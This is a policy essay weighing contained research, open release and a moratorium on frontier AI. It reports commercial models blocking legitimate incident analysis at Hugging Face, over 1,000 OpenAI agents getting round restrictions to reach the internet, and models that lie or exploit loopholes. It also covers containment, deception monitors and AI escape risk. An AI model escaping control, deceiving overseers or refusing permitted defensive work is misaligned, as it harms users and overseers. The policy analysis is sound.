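Even without rivals, there is a case for speed, because people die every year of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. Carlsmith tests this argument with rough figures. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than misaligned AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks completely, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

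### Holding the model

To contain a dangerous model, the laboratory has to stop thieves and keep control of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers can protect a model from terrorists and from employees who want to publish it for ideological reasons. They consider protection from the most capable states implausible because it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign researchers American companies depend on.

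They accept this because they think public release would be much worse. Terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to build a biological weapon. But their answer helps only with misuse. If a rival state can steal the newest model, every advance in the laboratory also speeds up the rival, and the careful developer loses the lead it planned to use for safety work.

Keeping control is a separate problem, especially when AI systems do the research. The laboratory can limit a model's hacking skills, train it to defer to people, disconnect the data centre from outside networks and confine the model to a simulated environment. It can also have other AI systems look for signs of deception, with people as the final check. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that thorough human review would slow development substantially, because machines would have to wait for people. A laboratory therefore can't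 review its AI researchers' work properly while letting them work at full speed. If it chooses speed, it is less well contained than the argument requires.

How well laboratories have contained their models so far is a separate empirical question. If they can't contain them, the case is seriously weakened, because fast research would produce the dangerous models and restricted release wouldn't protect them from theft.

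### Widening release

Developers sometimes widen access quickly. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, to allow time to assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). It released the model to the public on 9 July 2026. Anthropic also widened access to Fable 5 quickly.

Whether this continues depends on how fast safeguards improve compared with the models. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every four months and needs six months to make each one safe for the public, working on one at a time. After three years it will have built nine models and released five. It could catch up by skipping some models, but only if a much stronger model takes no longer to make safe. If safeguards keep falling behind, restricted release becomes permanent for the most capable models, and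 whoever runs the laboratory keeps an advantage over everyone else.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a more basic difficulty in a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Engineers made aircraft and Linux safer mostly by deploying them and fixing the failures that appeared. If AI is similar, safeguards mature because of release, and a developer that waits for mature safeguards before releasing may wait a very long time. Trusted access partly solves this, since vetted users will run into many ordinary faults. But they have little reason to try what a determined attacker would, so the developer also needs to pay testers to attack the system.

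### Who holds the position

Few people openly defend the full combination of fast research in containment and restricted release. Two detailed proposals and one company's stated plan each contain parts of it, and other companies have acted in ways that fit it without endorsing it.

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is the company that has declared this plan. It promises on its website to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and the only product it plans is a safe superintelligence. The company expects this to protect its researchers from short-term commercial pressure. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm, found no model, product, paper or public demonstration from it in the 29 months to mid-November 2026. But some commercial pressure remains. Gilead (2026), in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*,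 reported in August that the company had raised $7 billion and that investors were thought to be pushing for progress towards a launch. One investor said a model was only days away, but according to FutureSearch none had appeared by 25 November.

Safe Superintelligence is also committed to fast private research, but its published plan has no scheme for giving vetted users early access. Hospitals and software maintainers would have to wait along with everyone else, so the plan gives up the benefit to defenders that restricted release is meant to provide.

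Sutskever has also become less sure of this approach. When Patel asked whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the "rat race", which he said forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he thought development might take longer than expected, and he saw value in having the most powerful AI out in the world. He said he would release a superintelligence gradually in any case, and that he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, because people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine systems very different from the ones they have seen. He expects companies to become much more cautious, and governments and the public to want action, once they see how powerful AI is. A laboratory that hides its best models would delay that reaction.

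*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to this proposal on access. Hendrycks and colleagues would let verified virologists use dual-use capabilities, keep safeguards in place for new anonymous accounts, and cut off users who try to get around them. They want governments to test the safeguards, and developers to be presumptively liable for part of the damage when someone uses a model to cause serious harm. They propose this liability as an alternative to licensing, which they fear couldn't keep up with the technology. Meanwhile, development would continue, and countries would compete in areas such as chip manufacturing.

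But they would rule out, at least for now, the fastest research that a secured laboratory might do. Their main concern is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research on their successors without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They call such a project "currently ill-advised" and think that losing control of a full-speed recursion is "highly likely and the default".

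Avin's *AI Regulation*, a flow chart for regulating civilian models within one country, gives the most detailed sequence of steps towards public release. Developers would need permission to train a high-risk model, and training a very high-risk one would be a serious crime. A developer with permission would train a small version first and then larger ones, while outside evaluators tested the model. The developer would then identify fields where the model could do good and train it to specialise in them. After expert testing and public consultation, the developer would release the model gradually through a controlled channel, such as a monitored API.

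The developer would then have exclusive rights to the model for some years, much as a drug patent gives a company sole rights before generic versions appear. When those rights expired, independent auditors would examine the model again, taking into account how society had changed. If they found it safe, the developer or someone else would publish it as open source. If they found it dangerous, a national body or an international consortium would take it over. The developer could earn money from the model before it passed to the public, and so would have less reason to resist the transfer.

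Avin's plan supports the idea that release can widen, but its permissions and bans are hard to reconcile with fast research. He also acknowledges that the plan doesn't address several threats, including unknown attackers with large resources, models that suddenly begin to deceive their developers between training steps, and conflict between countries afraid of falling behind. Supporters of contained research would need an answer to all of these. When Avin drew the chart, work had not begun on the licensing system or on the public bodies that would take over dangerous models.

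Anthropic's conduct also resembles what this position recommends. It built Mythos Preview and gave it to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic presents this as a head start for defenders. But its chief executive has delayed a training run and proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself, so the company's declared policy is closer to pacing. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 is even weaker evidence of a general view, because the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

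### Who would run the laboratory

A company-run laboratory is the easiest to set up, because the company already has the researchers, computers and customers. But the company also has a conflict of interest, because it decides when its own safeguards are good enough and may want to release early to earn money or hold back to keep an advantage over competitors.

A government could run the laboratory instead. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival could see such a site by satellite and attack it before the work was finished. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

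An international laboratory, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre, might look less threatening, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that it has attracted less interest from policymakers. Carlsmith expects countries would struggle to evaluate and approve new models together without sharing algorithms and other secrets. He also fears that such arrangements would concentrate power over AI in too few hands.

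A service could also give users results without ever giving them access to the model. For instance, a vaccine company might submit a target, and the laboratory's staff would run the model, check the design for dangers and send it back. Avin's monitored API is only partly like this, because its users would still send their own requests to the model. The managed services that Anthropic permits for security firms are closer, because clients see only the finished product.

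Such a service would make it much harder to probe the safeguards or to copy the model by collecting its answers. It suits products that are safe to release, such as software patches, but is a poor fit for exploits or virus designs, which are themselves dangerous. Customers would have to tell the laboratory what they were working on, and the laboratory could use the same model to compete with them. The laboratory would also need enough staff to handle every order, so it could probably serve only a small part of the demand that an API meets.

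### The comparison with biology laboratories

Biologists already work with material that is too dangerous to distribute freely. Their laboratories have four biosafety levels, with stricter procedures at each, and anyone who wants hazardous material has to justify the request and get authorisation. The public benefits from the resulting vaccines without having access to the virus. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the biosafety levels as a precedent for AI containment that tightens as systems become more capable. The comparison also holds for accidents. A single leak can spread widely in both cases, because a virus reproduces itself and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

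The biosafety analogy works less well for deciding how much containment a project needs. A virologist usually knows which pathogen is in the sample and can choose the right laboratory before starting. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after months of training. They would have to choose the containment level by predicting the model's capabilities, or treat every large training run as potentially dangerous.

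Laboratory staff also use the model they are containing to write code and design its successor, whereas virologists don't rely on a virus to run their lab. Unlike a virus, a sufficiently capable AI system might study its containment and plan a way out, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues suggest limiting what such a system knows about its own situation. Once a developer gives trusted users access, it also has to keep a connection open between the model and the outside world.

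Protective suits, airlocks and decontamination slow down every experiment in a high-containment laboratory. Biologists accept the delay because they could not otherwise work with the pathogen at all.

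## The case for acceleration and broad release

Accelerationists regard delay as a harm in itself, and would rather fix problems as they appear than restrict the technology beforehand. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known early statement of this view in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that holding back a technology that could have prevented them is "a form of murder".

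The White House has since taken up much of the argument. It titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race". When Amodei asked for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported.

### Faster development, open access and published weights

Advocates often treat three claims as one: that developers should build stronger models faster, let everyone use them, and publish the weights. People can hold one claim without the others, and the claims sometimes conflict.

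Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, explains why. When anyone can download a strong model, companies that sell closed models can't charge as much. They have less profit to spend on the next model, and investors expect less from them. This gives people who mainly want faster research a reason to oppose publishing the weights.

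Lambert agrees with Ball about the economics but welcomes a slower frontier, which he thinks gives people more time to deal with new capabilities. He also thinks cheap open models reduce the power of a few laboratories and help ordinary businesses adopt AI. He wants the best closed models to stay several months ahead of the open ones, which amounts to a kind of staged release. The investor Tunguz (2026) doubts that open models slow innovation at all, since competition tends to speed it up. Both views could be partly right, because price pressure rewards efficient models but leaves less money for very large training runs.

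Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues mainly for wide access. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that he sees "personal superintelligence" for everyone as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments. A company could provide that access through an API without publishing the model's weights. The Trump administration wants fast development but does not always support open access. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration temporarily restricted foreign use of Fable 5 in June 2026.

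Jeremy Howard, a programmer and AI educator, comes close to holding all three claims. In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that people should open up and democratise recursive self-improvement, not slow it down. He adds that a laboratory that has the best model and calls for a slowdown should stop its own organisation from using that model.

The argument for open weights has the broadest support in the industry. In July 2026, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared a letter defending open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported 25 corporate signatories at the time, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 by early August. The signatories included OpenAI, which sells closed models and whose researchers also helped shape a petition for tools to slow AI down.

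### The cost of delay

Andreessen now makes an economic case. In *The real AI boom hasn't even started yet* (2026), he argues that rich economies have had 50 years of slow technological change and face declining population growth, so AI and robots are arriving just when they are needed. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he blames regulation, policy choices and infrastructure for many of the biggest barriers to progress.

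Even a short delay could do lasting harm. Suppose AI raises a country's annual growth from 2% to 3%. If the country gets it a year late, its output will be about 1% lower in every later year than without the delay, because it never makes up the missing year of faster growth. If AI also leads to new medicines, people will die during the delay whom those medicines could have saved.

This argument is much stronger against halting research than against limiting access. If a laboratory's staff use a private model to design a drug, patients can benefit without using the model themselves. But the argument does apply to some restrictions on access, such as Fable's limits on biology, because they make biologists wait, and accelerationists expect biologists to find the cures.

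Defenders of restriction reply that the same ability can both help and harm. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in testimony to Canadian legislators, available on openparliament.ca. He wants models that help with drug discovery, but asks whether developers should publish them if they might also help someone build a bioweapon more powerful than any before.

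Most of the benefits are also still forecasts. Amodei conceded in August that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to Kahn. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* points out that data centre investment accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. However, that figure measures spending on AI and is weak evidence of what people gain from using it.

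### Finding faults and defending systems

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) compares AI with open-source software. It recounts how programmers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled the code, and notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet. The signatories expect openness to help AI advance too. Outside researchers can examine open weights, find weaknesses and build safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that only its owner can detect.

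This is a good argument for letting many people study a model, but fixing a published model is harder than fixing published software. People who run web servers have a strong reason to install security fixes, since the flaws endanger them. But if a model's flaw is that it helps people attack others, attackers have a strong reason to keep the old version. Wide use through an API would reveal many of the same flaws while letting the developer fix them for everyone.

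Open models have a practical advantage for defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, which meant submitting real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says commercial models blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. They ran the model on their own computers, so no stolen credentials or attack data went to another company.

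David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI adviser, used the incident to argue for fewer restrictions. He said that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to handle. He saw "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models already perform (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Hugging Face drew the more modest lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready before an attack, and it said explicitly that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Anthropic's verification programme now addresses part of the complaint by aiming to decide on applications within two days. But the intruders in this attack moved through several internal systems over one weekend, so even a two-day wait could be too long for a team that hadn't applied in advance. Restrictions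 are therefore hardest to justify when a defender can't be vetted in time and an equivalent model is free to download.

Published weights are also harder to take away. The security researcher Niels Provos argues, as Noqta reports, that people who use them can stay on one exact version, audit its reasoning and keep using it whatever a government orders. He cites the overnight loss of access to Fable 5. This is an advantage for a hospital or a foreign company that builds its defences around a model, but it also means nobody can revoke a criminal's copy.

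More defenders also help only where defence can keep up with attack, and in biology it may not. Anthropic worries that defending against viruses weaponised with a model's help would take years even in the best case. The company has never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

### Entrenched firms and the marketing charge

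Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he argues that restriction creates another danger by letting a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may do.

Sacks went further in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). Regulatory capture here means shutting out competitors with rules that only a large company can easily satisfy. Sacks calls frontier AI "too powerful to centralize" and warns that a licensing agency would hold up American models for approval while China's went ahead.

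Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies or less capable models. He also described concentrating AI through regulation or distributing it widely as "a false choice". He thinks AI concentrates economic power mainly because powerful models, including open ones, need so much computing to train and run.

Sacks's own account of the market partly supports Amodei's point. In August 2025 he saw five major American companies "vigorously competing", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). By July 2026 he described the leading closed laboratories as a duopoly in model revenue. Federal law imposed little on them in between, so regulation is unlikely to be the main cause of this concentration. Restrictions could still make it worse, particularly if the companies set them. Whether anyone should restrict access is a separate question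 from who should decide on it.

Some critics think the warnings are a sales technique. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, called for a conditional, coordinated pause on 4 June and released Fable 5 on 9 June. The evidence that AI was becoming dangerous also advertised how capable Anthropic's models were. The article adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The real AI doomsday scenario?* uses the phrase "doom trolling".

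Anthropic has a motive to exaggerate. But the Fudan article also treats the company's refusal to drop its limits on military use as image-building, although Anthropic said the resulting government measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. If both profitable and costly behaviour count as marketing, it is hard to see what could disprove the article's claim.

The critics also differ in which warnings they dispute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called Anthropic's report on self-improvement a "bait and switch" because its main evidence was faster programming under human supervision. Someone could agree with him and still support restricting a model that finds thousands of serious software flaws, since the software's maintainers can check whether the flaws are real.

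Altman has changed his position since making the accusation. By September he was among those calling for slower development, and Elon Musk, founder of the rival developer xAI, replied to Amodei's essay by saying Amodei was "right", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. One might expect rivals to expose a false alarm, so their agreement is some evidence that the concern is sincere. It isn't strong evidence, because all the leading companies could benefit from rules that hinder newcomers.

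Supporters of open release and of racing also have interests at stake. Lambert says Nvidia gains from open models because they keep AI from being concentrated in a few large customers, which might design their own chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and each won several lucrative defence contracts. Such interests are a reason to look for independent tests of a claim, whichever side makes it.

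### Were the past alarms false?

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and no strong evidence of misuse appeared as it released larger versions. Concern about open weights rose again after GPT-4 in 2023. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, Lambert wrote in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects) that both waves of concern "came and went".

Developers can misjudge what people will do with a model. OpenAI worried about fake news, but a propagandist also needs accounts, an audience and some credibility, none of which a text generator supplies. Lambert similarly says that disinformation had different bottlenecks. Software attacks may also have bottlenecks of their own.

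However, the history of GPT-2 and GPT-4 is little evidence about whether a much stronger model is safe to release. If models become seriously dangerous only above some level of capability, every alarm about a model below that level will be false, including the last one before models reach it. The two episodes suggest that those models were below the level, but we can't infer from them where it is.

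Two cases are also very few. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases and no other information, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. If both alarms were wrong, the rule gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or one in four, that the next one is right. That is far too high to dismiss when the possible harm is large, and the estimate ignores everything people know about the new model.

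The harm people expected from GPT-2 was a guess, whereas Mythos Preview has already found serious flaws in real software. The remaining uncertainty is how many attackers could use this ability and whether defenders would fix the flaws first.

Some past warnings did prove correct. Lambert himself says that image generators are well past their first red line, because people can use open-weight models to make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent.

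Lambert also thinks that few people could run a model like Mythos even if they had the weights. He roughly estimates that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day, and an attacker would also need good software around the model. These requirements would stop most amateurs, but perhaps not a criminal group that expects a large ransom. Attackers may not need to rent a whole system, since marketplaces already sell access to open models by the amount of text they process.

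In July he went further and wrote that publishing Mythos's weights then would do relatively minor harm. But he expects much stronger models and greater risks, so he wants closed models to keep their lead of several months. Ball, who otherwise disagrees with him about open weights, wrote in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced that open models as capable as Kimi K3 make the world slightly more dangerous, and that at some point people will notice the difference. Both men therefore expect openness to become more dangerous as models improve, and the dispute is largely about when this will happen.

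Lambert's better objection is that outsiders can't judge an alarm about a model they can't use. When only a few partners have access to Mythos, everyone else depends on Anthropic's account of it. He wants independent organisations to measure hacking ability in open and closed models, and he wants restrictions to address specific dangers. Defenders of restriction can accept all of this. Independent measurement would also give them a way to admit that an alarm was false, as OpenAI in effect did when it published GPT-2.

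### What a rival gains

Trump rejects a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. If American laboratories stopped and Chinese ones didn't, the Chinese would presumably catch up. But restricting release lets laboratories keep working, so it affects a race differently.

If American laboratories are six months ahead and stop research for four months while their rivals continue at the same speed, their lead shrinks to two months. The loss may be smaller in practice, because catching up takes fewer resources than inventing, as Lambert notes, and the rivals would have less to copy. If the laboratories instead continue their research but release each model four months late, their private lead stays at six months, though the public sees a lead of only two.

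Restricted release can protect the private lead. Distillation requires answers from the stronger model, which a rival can't collect without access. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in "aggressive, malicious" ways. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said many companies use the technique. Lambert and Ball both think distillation explains little of Kimi K3's performance, so the protection may be modest.

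Publishing a model's weights gives rivals the model itself, so anyone whose main concern is a lead in capability should be wary of open weights, even if they favour fast research. Supporters of open weights usually focus instead on whose models the world uses. JPMorganChase describes the US as betting on the most capable models and China on wide adoption of cheaper ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models took the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, in July 2026. Lambert warns that a country that bans open models will lose its influence over the technology to whichever country builds them.

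In this second contest, restricting release can help a rival. If the delay is longer than the American lead, foreign customers will get the capability from a Chinese company first. In July, Lambert put the gap between the best closed and open models at perhaps three to five months, so a six-month delay could be too long. American companies would then lose customers, and the delay would do little to keep the capability from attackers. The argument is much weaker for a dangerous capability that nobody else offers, because customers can't switch to a rival.

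The restriction on foreign access to Fable 5 shows how allies may react. Kahn describes reports that the British government began to assess how losing American models would harm its economy and security. Britain also has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for its own AI capabilities. A vetting programme that admitted allied users would give them less reason to seek alternatives than a rule based on nationality would.

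Amodei's answer to the race argument is to slow AI development and hinder China at the same time. In his September essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. These critics have a point, since Amodei is asking China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation could look like if the US also restricts China's access to advanced computing.

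That reaction doesn't prove China would race regardless of what the United States did. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a faster start on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that Chinese coverage of warnings by Amodei and others was remarkably sympathetic. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments define urgent safety concerns together and share some research. The race argument is weaker against a joint slowdown, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt, provided each side can tell whether the other is keeping its promise.

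## The case for a moratorium

Supporters of a moratorium think restrictions on customers come too late. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, somebody could steal it even if the public has no access to it. The model might also be misaligned and do harm from inside the laboratory.

### Why stop before training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) criticizes AI governance for focusing on use and deployment while leaving the computing power behind dangerous training runs largely unregulated. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) add a practical reason to act earlier. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, they point out, governments have to control how people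 run models as well as how they train them. If the model can also do AI research, it may find training methods that need less computing power, which would weaken any limit on hardware.

The case also rests on how poorly AI models are understood. Engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can say with confidence why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Users still jailbreak today's models, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues infer that developers who haven't solved these easier problems are not on track to solve the harder ones before they build superintelligence. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform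 people at every task.

The survey measures only opinion, and a jailbreak is better evidence of weak safeguards than of a model with its own aims. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim, which is hard to dispute, that nobody can yet show a much stronger system would be safe.

Supporters also think a halt is easier to define than good conduct inside a laboratory. An inspector must use judgement to decide whether a company supervises its AI researchers properly, but a limit on the computation in a training run is a number. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can predict a model's capabilities reliably before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests of finished models as the main trigger because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. They would use tests to adjust the limit on computation as training methods improve.

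### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The letter set a minimum period but didn't tie the pause to any test of what the models could do.

Later that year *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a pause with such a trigger. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop training and deploying it, stop work on similar models, restrict access to those already released, and hold back related research. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same until they had adequate precautions. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among companies, a shared auditor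 or the law. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a result had to be to trigger a pause, and warned that competitors who agreed to pause together might break antitrust law.

Claude Mythos Preview is the kind of case that proponents of a moratorium had in mind, since its developer, Anthropic, found a serious capability before general release. Anthropic restricted access to the model, but the industry continued training. Developers adopted the proposed access controls without the pause in training.

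The superintelligence statement of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls instead for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Developers could in principle keep improving weaker systems under such a ban. But nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues want to stop well before that point.

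These calls have continued. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments in September not to wait for another warning shot. That month, in *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) became one of the US senators pressing for a pause, after more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got round the company's restrictions and reached the internet.

### The MIRI agreement

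Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and would oversee a technical body that tracks chips, reviews training runs and updates the limits. The treaty measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run performs:

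| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions the technical body authorises |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

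The ban's threshold would be lower than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, so the ban would have stopped some developers even in 2025.

Countries would have 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week but need two years for 10²⁴, so a banned run would be impractical on a smaller, undeclared cluster.

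A limit on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in five years would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. In two and a half years, one H100 could do the training that takes 16 today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a halt would fail without these restrictions.

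People could keep using existing models. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, could continue, and the technical body could let developers of medical technology or self-driving cars exceed the training limit. Factories would keep making AI chips under supervision.

The treaty would deny non-members AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the two countries stopped, it would be perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage a project or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The Council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, but a member could act before the review, so a country that misread its intelligence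 could start a war over a project that didn't exist.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

Inspectors could verify a halt on very large training runs fairly well. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s is far below what satellites and power readings can reliably reveal. Governments would therefore also need sales records and whistleblowers, and treaty members would offer those whistleblowers asylum.

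At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the work that operators reported. They could also slow the connections between chips, which, with 2025 methods, would hamper large-scale training but still allow the chips to run models.

If someone suspected a hidden site, the Council could order an inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no such right. A veto would at least alert the other country, and both countries' intelligence services would keep watching.

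Forbidden research is much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, search warrants, automated code review and sting operations. It cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

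Two things make the task less difficult. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers need far more computing power to find out which. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, so governments could keep track of many of them. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

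Automated research could undo the second advantage, because a copy of an AI researcher is easier to hide than a person. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more intrusively than they could monitor people, but only the systems they knew about. The claim that a halt is easy to check therefore holds for large training runs but largely fails for research, which becomes harder to check as AI does more of it.

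### Chips that accumulate during the pause

Even a treaty that everyone obeys may become less stable, because countries can keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind it. If the leader stops and the rival doesn't, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, since it advances partly by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. If both stop but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, a rival that starts cheating two years into the pause would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

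The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so deterring it takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the countries are willing to pay once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the pause last 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries instead commit to verified safety research, the pause becomes more valuable to them and can last 25.5 months.

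Gan's figures are illustrative assumptions, so they don't predict how long a real treaty would last, but they show why a treaty that freezes models without limiting chip supply would be hard to sustain. The MIRI draft allows but doesn't require the Council to cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. A cap would lengthen Gan's timeline. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the benefits of current AI.

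### What would end it

MIRI's treaty has no planned end date, and Scher and colleagues say the halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had years of success, experts agreed on methods for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse existed, and an internationally monitored project could proceed with caution.

A condition for lifting a moratorium, such as expert agreement, is hard to turn into a rule. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to try to meet the letter of any condition, whether or not doing so makes AI safer, while others might try to keep the ban after the danger has passed. A fixed expiry date is unambiguous, but developers who expected the ban to lapse would spend the time preparing to race. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none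 with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

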